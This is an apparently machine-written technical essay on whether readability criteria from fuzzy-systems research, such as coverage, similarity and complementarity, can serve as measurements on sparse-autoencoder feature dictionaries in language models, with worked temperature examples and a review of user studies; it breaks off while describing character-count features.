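# Fuzzy-system readability criteria as tests for learned feature dictionaries in neural networks

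## Fuzzy sets, feature dictionaries and how one can be read as the other

A fuzzy set is a category to which things belong by degree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Engineers use these sets to build systems of rules like "if the room is cold, open the valve", and researchers have spent decades on formal criteria for when a person can read the categories. Roughly, the categories should differ clearly in what belongs to them, cover the whole range and overlap little, and each item's degrees of membership should add up to one. A feature dictionary is a newer kind of collection, made up of thousands of graded features that people also want to read. A small auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), extracts these features from the activity inside a larger neural network.

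The sets in a fuzzy system and the features in a dictionary are both overlapping, graded categories with names attached, so criteria written for fuzzy systems might serve as measurements on feature dictionaries. No published work appears to have applied these criteria to SAEs. Doing so first requires defining the sense in which a feature is a fuzzy set.

### Fuzzy sets and partitions

*Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) begins with classes that have no sharp criterion of membership, such as tall men or numbers much greater than 1. A fuzzy set over a collection of objects is a membership function, which gives each object a membership degree between 0 and 1. Zadeh's example degrees for the numbers much greater than 1 are 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. The choice of degrees is subjective, but the resulting function is exact. An ordinary set is the special case in which the function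 takes only the values 0 and 1.

Zadeh insisted that membership degrees are not probabilities, although they look like them. The number 10 is known exactly, so its degree of 0.2 reflects the vagueness of the phrase "much greater than 1" rather than a one-in-five chance that 10 qualifies.

A single fuzzy set is rarely useful alone. Outdoor temperature, for example, can be described with three sets named cold, mild and hot. Cold has degree 1 up to 5 °C and falls linearly to 0 at 15 °C. Mild rises from 0 at 5 °C to 1 at 15 °C, then falls to 0 at 25 °C. Hot rises from 0 at 15 °C to 1 at 25 °C. A day at 12 °C is then cold to degree 0.3, mild to degree 0.7 and hot to degree 0. Together, the three sets form a fuzzy partition of temperature. Most people would find this partition easy to read, and the formal criteria are attempts to explain why. However, Mencar and Fanelli (2008), in *Interpretability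 constraints for fuzzy information granulation*, found no agreement in the field on which criteria to adopt.

### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number (its activation) for every input. In a language model, the input at any moment is a token, which is a word or piece of a word, together with the text before it. Trying to understand such a network by finding out what each neuron responds to mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to one coherent concept is called monosemantic.

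A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, or direction in activation space. This works because only a few features are present in any one input.

An SAE tries to undo the packing. Let x be the list of activations at one place in the network for one token. The encoder computes an activation for every feature i:

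fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned list of weights, and b and cᵢ are learned offsets. The maximum with zero turns every negative result into exactly zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the original activations as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Each dᵢ is a decoder direction, the vector that feature i adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The number of features, m, is usually larger than the number of neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

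With so many directions to choose from, good reconstruction alone would be easy and would tell a reader nothing. Training therefore also enforces sparsity. In the original recipe the SAE minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

so every bit of activation costs something, and a larger λ leaves fewer features on. The decoder directions have length one. Without that condition the SAE could dodge the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations on each input. The choice matters for anyone who wants to treat activations as degrees, because the penalty shrinks the size of activations as well as their number, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, note in their survey of 138 studies.

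The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on one input. Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, includes dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features, each available with a small, medium or large L0, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used dictionaries of 16,384 features with an L0 between 10 and 20, so about one feature in a thousand is active on any given token.

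In the dictionary of 4,096 features that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 were dead, meaning that none of 100 million examples activated them. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains one cause, which arises at the start of training. Suppose one entry of x stays near 1,000 for every input, while the others vary by about 1. A feature that starts with a weight of −0.01 on that entry receives a constant input of about −10 from it and never fires.

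Whether a feature counts as dead also depends on the text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through a dictionary of 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B. When the text was split into stretches of 256 tokens, 15% of the features never activated. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, the share was 5%, and on a corpus closer to the SAE's training data it was 1%.

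### How a feature gets a name

Training produces features without names. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a feature, which is a number that the SAE computes, from a concept, which is a description in ordinary language. Each feature therefore needs a description, and because there are thousands of features, another language model nearly always writes these descriptions.

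*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure for neurons. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron fired and wrote a short explanation. It then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. Bricken and colleagues did the same for SAE features with Anthropic's model Claude, using 540 predictions per feature. They took half of the test passages from across the feature's whole range of activation, so that a label's score would not depend only on the strongest activations.

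Paulo and colleagues made the process cheap enough to run on millions of features. Their explainer model is given 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a label such as "words related to American football positions". In detection scoring, a second model is given the label and picks out the sentences that activate the feature. In fuzzing, a name unrelated to fuzzy sets, it predicts whether the highlighted tokens in each sentence are the ones that activate the feature. These are all auto-interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from its label alone. They do not measure how well people could do so with the same label.

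The label an explainer writes for a feature depends on which passages it is given. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples gives concise labels that fit those examples but miss much of the rest, while using examples from every tenth of the activation range can give labels too broad to mean anything. In fuzzy-set terms, the first kind of label describes the full members of the set, and the second is meant to cover everything with a membership degree above zero.

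Detection and fuzzing also leave out how strongly a feature activates. Paulo and colleagues defend this by arguing that a feature is off nearly everywhere, so a simple on/off prediction could capture most of its variance. That is reasonable for testing labels, but a fuzzy reading requires that a feature at a third of its strength mean something different from the same feature at full strength, and these methods don't test that.

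### From activation to membership degree

A feature's activation has no fixed upper limit, and a membership degree has to lie between 0 and 1. The simplest repair is to divide. Let Mᵢ be the largest activation that feature i reaches on a fixed corpus. Its relative activation on an input x is

μᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) / Mᵢ

If a feature's maximum activation is 10 and it fires at 4 on some token, its relative activation there is 0.4. Reading these values as degrees of membership makes each feature that fires at least once a fuzzy set over tokens in their contexts. A dead feature never fires, so its relative activation would be zero divided by zero, and it is sensible to treat its set as empty.

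The rescaling has precedents. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the minimum and maximum of each feature's activations on a set of images to rescale them to between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to dividing by the maximum whenever the feature is off on at least one image. Bricken and colleagues divide each feature's range into bands at evenly spaced fractions of its maximum. Neither work treats the result as a membership degree. Reading it as one is a translation into fuzzy-set terms, and so is every fuzzy measurement based on that reading.

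Logicians have taken a similar step for neurons. Description logics are formal languages for stating how concepts relate, for instance that every penguin is a bird. In their fuzzy versions, a concept is a function from objects to the interval from 0 to 1. Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020), in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*, applied such a logic to trained networks. Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré (2021), in *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences*, treat each neuron as a concept and its output for an input as that input's degree of membership. The higher the output, the more typical a member the input is. They contrast this with an earlier proposal by Bart Kosko, who took the neurons as the objects and the state of the whole network at one instant as a single fuzzy set. Kosko's version would give one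 set per input, so only the version with one set per neuron, or per feature, yields sets that a label can name.

Giordano and colleagues also report a proof that a network read in this way satisfies a set of weighted rules taken directly from its connections. The proof requires an activation function that always increases and whose outputs are above 0 and at most 1. An SAE feature is exactly 0 on most inputs, so the theorem does not carry over to feature dictionaries, although the definition does.

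Dividing by the maximum is useful because the result doesn't depend on a feature's scale. If someone doubles a feature's activations and halves its decoder direction, the reconstruction and the relative activation both stay the same. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that raw activations are hard to compare between dictionaries because different conventions for decoder length change their scale. However, relative activation hides how much a feature contributes, since a feature that barely affects the reconstruction and one that dominates it both reach degree 1 somewhere.

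The maximum is also sensitive to outliers, since a single extreme input can set it. Measurements of this for SAE features are hard to find, but *Theory and Tools for the Conversion of Analog to Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) gives figures for one layer of an image network. The largest activation was 23.16, while 99.9% of activations were below 6.83. Dividing by the maximum would give an activation of 6.83 a degree of only 0.29, and fewer than one activation in a thousand would reach 0.5, a common threshold for saying that a fuzzy set covers an item. A dictionary could therefore fail a coverage test because of a few outliers.

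*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied outliers in language models, which are huge values that appear at a few token positions. In Llama models these sit mainly on the marker that opens every text, and 62 features fired almost only there. If a feature fires on both that marker and ordinary words, the marker may set the feature's maximum and push its scaled values on ordinary words towards zero. Leaving out the first position is an easy precaution, but it doesn't work for every model. It cut the share of variance along the single dominant direction from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

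Dividing by a high percentile and capping the result at 1 is more robust. *HeiSD* (2026), a paper on robot control, does this with the 95th percentile of its signals. The top 5% of values then all count as full members, just as every temperature below 5 °C is fully cold, and their relative order is lost. For SAE features, the percentile has to be computed over active inputs only, because a typical feature is active on about one token in a thousand and its 99th percentile over all tokens is therefore zero.

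Even with a good scale, low degrees are hard to interpret. One of the features that Bricken and colleagues examined fires on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Only 25% of the tokens are Arabic where the feature is barely active, compared with 98% where its activation exceeds 5. The weakly activating tokens are a mixture of Arabic and other tokens, and hardly any are half Arabic in the way that a day at 10 °C is half cold. Relative activation here therefore behaves more like a rough guide to how likely the label is to apply, a reading that Zadeh ruled out for membership degrees. Although relative activation has the form of a membership degree, whether it can be interpreted as one needs checking for each feature.

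### Four mismatches

A fuzzy partition divides one ordered variable, such as temperature, into sets such as cold, mild and hot, so a designer can check each set against its neighbours. A feature dictionary covers many subjects. The one that Bricken and colleagues studied has features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64 code, which do not lie on a common scale. Criteria that refer to neighbouring sets therefore apply only to groups of features that represent different ranges of the same quantity.

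Feature dictionaries are also much larger than fuzzy partitions. A partition normally has fewer than ten terms, few enough to keep in mind at once. Three sets make three pairs to compare, whereas 16,384 features make about 134 million. With that many pairs, at least one will almost certainly break a rule that every pair must be distinct, and an average over all pairs will hide the failures.

The designer of a partition usually picks the words first and then draws the sets to fit them. Castiello, Fanelli and colleagues instead derive the sets from clusters in data and attach the words afterwards, but they still know which variable they are dividing, and the words available for it already form a scale. With an SAE, as Peng and colleagues point out, nobody needs to know beforehand which concepts will turn up. The label is a guess about a set that already exists, so two features may get the same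 name even though clearly different inputs activate them.

Finally, the sets in a partition are alternative descriptions of the same quantity, as cold and mild are for temperature, so it makes sense for their degrees to add up to one. A decoder instead adds its active features together, and a token may need one feature for its script, another for its topic and a third for its grammar. TopK introduces some competition, since a feature can lose its place to stronger ones, but the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained allow 64 active features on every token. The training objective does not push the relative activations of those 64 towards a total of one.

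## The criteria for readable fuzzy partitions and their 2009 test on people

### How fuzzy systems lost their readable terms

For roughly the first 25 years of fuzzy systems, researchers took readability for granted, and few wrote about it. Engineers drew the sets to fit an expert's own words, so people could read the resulting rules. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, date this period from 1965 to 1990.

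In the 1990s researchers found that expert knowledge was not enough for complex systems, and began to learn the sets and rules from data. Sometimes there is no alternative. A system that learns from a continuous stream of data needs constant updating, and *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017) points out that no expert could do this by hand. The learned systems were accurate, but their rules were very complicated and rarely as readable as people wanted.

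The damage can happen within a single variable. A triangular fuzzy set has three adjustable numbers for its left foot, peak and right foot. A learning algorithm such as backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, adjusts these numbers to reduce the system's output error, which doesn't depend on the sets' names. Training can therefore move the set named "medium" to the left of the set named "small", or make two sets overlap almost completely, if that improves the output. The rules are still grammatical English, but anyone who trusts the words will predict the wrong behaviour. Bodenhofer and Bauer (2003), in *A Formal Model of Interpretability of Linguistic Variables*, draw a partition with "medium" and "small" in the wrong order and remark that an enormous number of papers contain pictures like it.

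José Valente de Oliveira proposed a remedy in two papers. *Towards neuro-linguistic modeling* (1999) argues that optimisation without constraints cannot guarantee sets that a person could name. It therefore proposes listing the properties of nameable sets, turning each into a mathematical constraint, and optimising within those constraints. *Semantic constraints for membership function optimization* (1999) explains how to add the constraints to a method such as backpropagation. Galende, Gacto and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison and Design of Interpretable Linguistic vs. Scatter FRBSs*, list the properties as distinguishability, coverage, normality and natural zero positioning. Natural zero positioning means that the set for the term "about zero", if there is one, should peak at zero. Fazendeiro and Valente de Oliveira, in *Semantic issues in the tuning of fuzzy systems with genetic algorithms*,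 later applied such constraints to a system that automatically controls drug-induced muscle relaxation, aiming to keep the terms readable without losing performance.

Other researchers added their own constraints. In a 2008 survey, Mencar and Fanelli described these constraints in one notation, criticised them, and tried to separate the different things that authors meant by "interpretable". Bodenhofer and Bauer mean that someone can estimate what a system will do by reading only its rules, whereas Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, mean that the model expresses the behaviour of the real system in an understandable way. A model whose rules are clear but wrong about the world would meet only the first definition.

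### The criteria and their formulas

Suppose that a partition divides a variable x into K fuzzy sets, with membership functions μ₁ to μ_K.

**Normality** means that every set has at least one full member, so for each i there is some x with μᵢ(x) = 1. If no temperature were fully hot, the word "hot" would have no clear example. In a feature dictionary, every feature that ever fires meets this criterion automatically, because its relative activation is 1 somewhere.

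**Convexity** means that membership does not dip and rise again along the scale. Whenever y lies between x and z,

μᵢ(y) ≥ min(μᵢ(x), μᵢ(z))

If 10 °C and 20 °C are both mild to degree 0.7, then 15 °C must be mild to at least 0.7. The condition makes sense only for items that have an order, such as temperatures, so it doesn't apply to tokens.

**Distinguishability** has several measures, and two of them are common. Similarity is the size of the intersection of two sets divided by the size of their union:

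S(A, B) = ∫ min(μ_A(x), μ_B(x)) dx / ∫ max(μ_A(x), μ_B(x)) dx

It is 0 for sets with no members in common and 1 for identical sets. For separate items such as tokens, sums replace the integrals. Possibility is the highest point of the intersection:

Π(A, B) = maxₓ min(μ_A(x), μ_B(x))

Similarity and possibility can disagree widely when one set lies inside another. Let A, labelled "mild", be a triangle from 0 to 40 degrees with its peak at 20, and let B, labelled "almost exactly 20 degrees", be a triangle from 19 to 21 with the same peak. B takes up a twentieth of the area of A, so the similarity is 0.05 and the sets look distinct. But the possibility is 1, because 20 is a full member of both. Whether the sets are distinguishable depends on whether a reader minds that everything in B also belongs to A.

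**Coverage** means that every item belongs to at least one set to a degree of at least some threshold ε:

maxᵢ μᵢ(x) ≥ ε for every x

The usual threshold is 0.5, although Gacto and colleagues require only that the degree be above zero. Below, "the coverage" of a partition means the largest ε it satisfies, which is the highest degree to which its worst-covered item belongs to any set.

**Complementarity** means that the degrees add up to one:

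μ₁(x) + μ₂(x) + … + μ_K(x) = 1 for every x

Partitions with this property are called Ruspini partitions or strong fuzzy partitions. Gacto and colleagues again use a looser version, in which the sum should be near one.

**Limited overlap** caps how many sets can have μᵢ(x) > 0 at any one x. On an ordered scale the natural cap is two, since a temperature between cold and mild should not also count as hot. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar describe a counterpart for rules, in which few rules should fire at once so that a user can follow what each contributes. Co-firing indices measure this.

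**A justifiable number of terms** is a limit on K. Drawing on psychological studies of memory, Alonso, Castiello and Mencar set the maximum at nine and call three to five convenient.

**Error-free reconstruction** means that the membership degrees preserve the original value. Give each set a representative point pᵢ, such as its peak, and compute

x̂ = (μ₁(x)p₁ + … + μ_K(x)p_K) / (μ₁(x) + … + μ_K(x))

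The partition reconstructs without error if x̂ = x for every x. When the degrees add up to one, the denominator is one and the formula has the same form as an SAE's decoder, with the points pᵢ in place of the decoder directions. Error-free reconstruction is the only fuzzy criterion that SAE training already optimizes for directly, though only approximately.

### A worked example from 0 to 40 degrees

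A temperature scale from 0 to 40 °C can be divided into three triangular fuzzy sets, Cold, Mild and Hot, which peak at 0, 20 and 40 °C. Membership in Cold falls from 1 at 0 °C to 0 at 20 °C. Membership in Mild rises from 0 at 0 °C to 1 at 20 °C, then falls back to 0 at 40 °C. Membership in Hot rises from 0 at 20 °C to 1 at 40 °C.

The area under cold is 10 and the area under mild is 20. They cross at 10°, where both have degree 0.5, so their intersection is a triangle with a base of 20, a height of 0.5 and an area of 5. Their union has an area of 10 + 20 − 5 = 25, so their similarity is 5/25 = 0.20. Coverage is lowest at 10° and 30°, where the highest degree in any set is 0.5. The degrees add up to one at every temperature.

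Suppose a designer thinks mild overlaps its neighbours too much and narrows it to run from 10° to 30°. The similarity drops to 0.09, as intended, but coverage falls below the usual threshold, because cold and mild now cross at about 13°, where each has a degree of only 0.33. The degrees also no longer add up to one. At 10° the total is 0.5, since that temperature is half cold and not mild at all.

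The table below adds two other changes. In one, the feet of mild move outwards to −10° and 50°. In the other, the triangles become trapezoids. Cold is 1 up to 5° and reaches 0 at 15°, mild is 1 from 15° to 25° and reaches 0 at 5° and 35°, and hot is 0 up to 25° and reaches 1 at 35°. The last column shows the reconstruction of a temperature of 12°, with 0°, 20° and 40° as the representative points.

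| Sets | Similarity of neighbours | Possibility | Coverage | Sum of degrees | 12° becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles, mild from 0 to 40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 12.0° |
| Mild narrowed to 10–30 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 to 1 | 6.7° |
| Mild widened to −10–50 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 to 1.33 | 12.9° |
| Trapezoids | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 14.0° |

In every row, possibility and coverage are equal. Between two peaks, one set falls while the other rises, so they cross at a single height. That height is the maximum of their intersection, which is the possibility, and also the highest membership degree at the worst-covered point, which is the coverage. A designer wants low possibility and high coverage, so any gain on one is an equal loss on the other. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar call the two requirements "somewhat conflicting" and report that designers usually resolve the conflict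 by making neighbouring sets cross at 0.5.

Similarity can be lowered without reducing coverage. The trapezoids have the same similarity as the narrowed triangles, exactly 1/11, but keep their coverage because they have steeper slopes and still cross at 0.5. If each slope were 1 degree wide, similarity would fall below 0.01 and coverage would stay at 0.5. However, the trapezoids lose information in reconstruction: 18° and 22° are both fully mild, so both are reconstructed as 20°. As the slopes get steeper, the sets approach ordinary yes/no categories, which are perfectly distinguishable but lack the gradations that fuzzy sets were supposed to provide.

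A low similarity score alone does not show that a partition has improved, because the same score of 0.09 can come from a partition with a gap around 13° or from one that covers the whole range.

Galende and colleagues note a further limitation, which is that most partition metrics reach their best value on evenly spaced strong partitions like the triangles in the first row. An optimiser that pursues such a metric will drift towards the same textbook shape whatever the variable. This was one reason to develop relative indices, which compare a tuned partition with an earlier one that somebody already considered readable. The best known is GM3M:

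GM3M = ∛(δ · γ · ρ)

Here δ falls as the peaks move, γ falls as the proportions of the left and right sides change, and ρ measures how much of the original area the tuned sets share. A value of 1 means tuning changed nothing. The index needs a trusted starting point, such as an expert's partition, and a newly trained feature dictionary doesn't have one.

### Deriving the criteria from the words

Most authors defend the criteria as common sense. Bodenhofer and Bauer instead try to derive them from how the words relate to each other. Their starting point is that people know a good deal about "small", "medium" and "large" before they see any numbers. Medium comes between the other two, for example, and anything small is also "at most medium". A partition is interpretable, in their sense, if the fuzzy sets preserve every such relationship. Let S(u) be the fuzzy set for the word u. Then for each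 relation R between words and its counterpart Q between fuzzy sets,

R(u, v) implies Q(S(u), S(v))

The definition is only as strong as its list of relations. The paper's first example includes only order and inclusion. It has nine expressions, made from the three adjectives alone or with "at least" or "at most" in front. The paper proves that, for normal sets, the partition meets the definition if the three adjectives are in the right order. It also notes a defect, which is that the partition would still pass if all three adjectives shared the same fuzzy set.

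The second example adds "and" and "or", which brings the number of expressions to 173. It also adds more relationships: nothing can be "small and at least medium", "small or medium" must mean the same as "at most medium", and "at most medium or large" must include everything. For normal sets, Bodenhofer and Bauer prove that a partition preserves all these relationships exactly when the sets are in the right order, each set is convex, and the degrees add up to one everywhere (complementarity). Convexity and complementarity therefore follow from the meanings of the words.

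They compute "and" and "or" with the Łukasiewicz operations, in which "a and b" has degree max(a + b − 1, 0) and "a or b" has degree min(a + b, 1). A temperature that is cold to degree 0.4 and mild to degree 0.6 is then "cold and mild" to degree 0, even though the two sets overlap there. With these operations, requiring "cold and mild" to be empty means that the two degrees never add up to more than one. Requiring the three words together to cover everything means that the total is never less than one. Complementarity follows from these two requirements.

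With the other common choice, where "and" is the minimum and "or" is the maximum, the same temperature would be "cold and mild" to degree 0.4. The relationships would then hold only if the sets did not overlap and every temperature were a full member of exactly one. Bodenhofer and Bauer say they chose the Łukasiewicz operations partly because these fit Ruspini partitions. Their theorem therefore supports complementarity for someone who accepts the Łukasiewicz reading of "and", but it gives much less support to the idea that ordinary speakers need degrees to add up to one. They also based the relationships on their own sense of what almost everyone understands, which they did not test on anyone.

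The theorem is still useful for tuning partitions. An algorithm that tunes three trapezoids independently has twelve numbers to adjust. Bodenhofer and Bauer show that all the permitted partitions with straight slopes depend on only four numbers, which mark where each transition between neighbours starts and ends. An algorithm that adjusts just these four has a smaller space to search and cannot produce a partition that is unreadable by their definition.

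*Interpretable Fuzzy Partitioning of Classified Data with Variable Granularity* (Castiello, Fanelli and colleagues, 2018) builds the constraints into learning in another way. Its method compresses labelled data into a few representative points, projects these onto each variable, and considers a possible boundary wherever two neighbouring points have different labels. It then searches for the smallest set of boundaries that separates the classes and draws trapezoidal fuzzy sets around those boundaries. The sets' membership degrees always add up to one, so every partition is strong. If a variable needs no boundary, it gets a single set and drops out of the rules.

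### Cointension

Except for the requirement of order, all of these criteria depend on the shapes of the sets, not their names. If somebody swapped two labels in the temperature example, so that the set peaking at 0° became "hot" and the one peaking at 40° became "cold", the similarity, coverage, sums and reconstruction would stay the same. A check on the order of the words would catch a swap that put "mild" at one end, but it could miss this one, which leaves "mild" in the middle, unless it also fixed the direction of the scale. Even words in the right order can be wrong for the purpose, since 20° is mild for a day outdoors but cold for a bath.

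The missing condition is cointension, a term from Zadeh. A fuzzy set and a concept in a reader's mind are cointensive if they refer to nearly the same things. When a rule contains the word "hot", the system uses its fuzzy set and the reader uses a concept, and only the word connects the two. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar treat cointension as the essence of interpretability. *Interpretability of Fuzzy Information Granules* (Mencar, 2009) applies the idea to granules, which are groups of data described by a fuzzy set or a combination of fuzzy sets. It likewise describes interpretable granules as those that are cointensive with human knowledge.

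Cointension is hard to measure without asking people. One published index avoids the problem by treating the rules as logical propositions and computing how far they obey basic laws of logic. The reasoning is that readers expect these laws to hold, so a system that breaks them will behave in ways readers do not foresee. Logical consistency is therefore necessary for cointension but not sufficient, because a system could pass the test perfectly with "hot" attached to the wrong temperatures. Gacto and colleagues even define cointension as how closely a model's behaviour matches that of the thing it models, without reference to a reader.

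A more direct measure, which does not come from this literature, would be to ask readers to what degree the word applies to each item in a sample, then compute the similarity S between their ratings and the fuzzy set. Auto-interpretability scores for SAE features have a similar design, but with a language model in place of human readers.

### The 2009 poll and later user studies

All of these criteria are claims about readers, so the obvious way to test them is to ask people. Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez ran a web poll to evaluate the most widely used interpretability indices in *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* (2009). Each index is a single number computed from a fuzzy system and meant to reflect how easily people can understand it. Alonso and Magdalena presented the work at a conference the same year in *An Experimental Study on the Interpretability of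 Fuzzy Systems* (2009).

The paper reports "a huge diversity of answers" from respondents, which looked completely different at first glance. Careful comparison revealed some profiles of users, so at least part of the disagreement followed a pattern. The paper concludes that no numerical index would be widely accepted, and that an index should itself be fuzzy and easy to adapt to the problem and to the user's own standards. The follow-up, *Combining users preferences and quality criteria into a new index*, arranges the aspects of interpretability from the poll in a hierarchy that can incorporate each user's preferences.

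The poll probably did not test distinguishability, coverage or complementarity in a way that could confirm them. It examined the most used indices, which Gacto and colleagues describe as counts of rules, conditions in the rules, variables and fuzzy sets. Gacto and colleagues also found no widely accepted measures for the meaning of sets or rules, and Alonso, Castiello and Mencar report that most published indices deal only with structure. The summary of the poll includes no separate result for any of the partition criteria. The safest reading is that the poll compared measures of a system's size and structure with people's judgements, which varied too much for one number to match them all.

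This still matters for the partition criteria, because if people disagree about something as simple as whether a system with fewer rules is easier to understand, a universal threshold such as 0.5 for coverage needs its own evidence. Given the profiles, averages over respondents could also mislead, since a measure might work well for one group of readers and badly for another.

*Interpretability and complexity of design in the creation of fuzzy logic systems* reports a study that asked 25 expert practitioners about simplicity. Many earlier papers had claimed, without asking anyone, that reducing the number of rules makes a system more interpretable. The experts again gave diverse answers. The paper claims to be the first user study of interpretability and complexity in the creation of fuzzy systems, which has to be taken narrowly given the earlier poll. Its sample is small, and practitioners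 who design fuzzy systems are not the users whom readable terms are meant to help.

In the most recent study, *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases*, Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues (2025) built FuzzIC, a tool that computes several criteria from the literature for a given set of rules, and tested the criteria on users. The results were more encouraging. Some criteria captured properties that made the rules significantly easier to interpret, while others mattered less than expected. This suggests that testing criteria one at a time can tell good ones from bad ones, whereas an overall index runs into the disagreement that the poll found. However, the study again examined rule bases rather than partitions. Direct evidence on whether people understand a partition better when its neighbours have a similarity of 0.09 instead of 0.20 is hard to find.

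### The dispute over whether fuzzy systems are readable

In *Does machine learning need fuzzy logic?*, Hüllermeier (2015) calls the interpretability of learned fuzzy systems a myth and says that researchers usually assert it without presenting and inspecting a learned model. Hüllermeier has worked in both fuzzy logic and machine learning, and the paper is openly an opinion piece.

Hüllermeier argues that a single rule may be clear, but an accurate system often needs hundreds. A system with ten variables, three terms for each variable, and a rule for every combination has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. Hüllermeier also questions the assumption that people find rules easier to understand than formulas. Medical researchers like logistic regression because its formula gives each factor a weight with a clear meaning, such as how much smoking raises the probability of lung cancer.

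His objection to learned fuzzy sets applies more directly to the partition criteria. An algorithm fits the sets to one sample of data, so a different sample would give somewhat different sets, and any match with the real meaning of a word would be luck. Data also don't usually fall into groups that correspond to words. For example, the ages of people in a population do not form three clusters for young, middle-aged and old. The objection also applies to strong partitions. The trapezoids that Castiello and colleagues draw satisfy the formulas by construction, but their boundaries still depend on where the data happened to change class.

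Even a well-placed set may mean little to the reader. Hüllermeier's example comes from a standard dataset of iris flowers, where a rule might contain the condition "petal length is medium". Someone who isn't a botanist won't know what length this means. The plain interval from 3.5 to 5.1 would be clearer, although its sharp edges are artificial. Cointension requires a reader who already has the concept, and many readers have no concept of a medium petal for the fuzzy set to match.

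He is equally sceptical of interpretability indices because he thinks interpretability cannot be measured as objectively as they imply. The poll supports this view, and the researchers who ran it reached a similar conclusion about purely numerical indices.

Defenders of fuzzy systems concede some of this. Four years earlier, the editorial of *Special issue on interpretable fuzzy systems* had called it a misleading but widespread belief that fuzzy systems are interpretable no matter how people design them. It maintained that fuzzy logic makes readable models easier to build, because fuzzy variables and rules are close to natural language. *Fuzzy data mining and management of interpretable and subjective information* (Marsala and Bouchon-Meunier, 2015), in the same journal volume as Hüllermeier's paper, defends fuzzy methods, arguing that fuzzy sets can handle interpretable and subjective information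 in both the input data and the results of an analysis.

*A Note to Interpretable Fuzzy Models and Their Learning*, which cites Hüllermeier, goes further. It points to an established theory of fuzzy models based on linguistic expressions, and gives four cases to show that such models can be both interpretable and learned from data. The cases show that the combination is possible, but they do not refute Hüllermeier's claim that current methods tend to produce models that are less interpretable than non-fuzzy ones. He did not deny that fuzzy logic can help in building interpretable models, and he accepted that others had made interesting contributions to the subject.

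Researchers still disagree about how much of the readability survives when the fuzzy sets are not built from words. Hüllermeier attributes the good reputation of fuzzy systems to the early ones, which experts understood because they had written them. He argues that learning changes the person from the producer of the model to its consumer. Valente de Oliveira's constraints were meant to keep the model readable for that consumer, and for a variable like temperature they do rule out the worst cases, such as sets in the wrong order.

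## Features that divide one ordered quantity among themselves

Some features in a dictionary lie on a common scale, as cold, mild and hot do, and the fuzzy criteria apply to them almost as written. In the best-studied case, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a family of features in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to successive ranges of one quantity, the number of characters since the last line break.

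### The character-count features

Source code, email archives and court rulings often have a fixed line width. To predict the line breaks in such text, a model needs the number of characters already on the line, the line width and the length of the next word. Tokens don't include character counts, so the model has to compute them.

Gurnee and colleagues took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and inserted new ones so that no line exceeded a chosen width, from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

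The features come from a dictionary of 10 million that the team trained with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. The team computed every feature's average activation at each character count. For ten features, this average varied smoothly and strongly with the count. Each feature's activation rises and falls over its own range, for example from about 35 to 55 characters or from about 45 to 65. The ranges widen at higher counts, much as people and animals perceive large numbers less finely than small ones. At most character counts, two features are active, and one weakens as the next strengthens.

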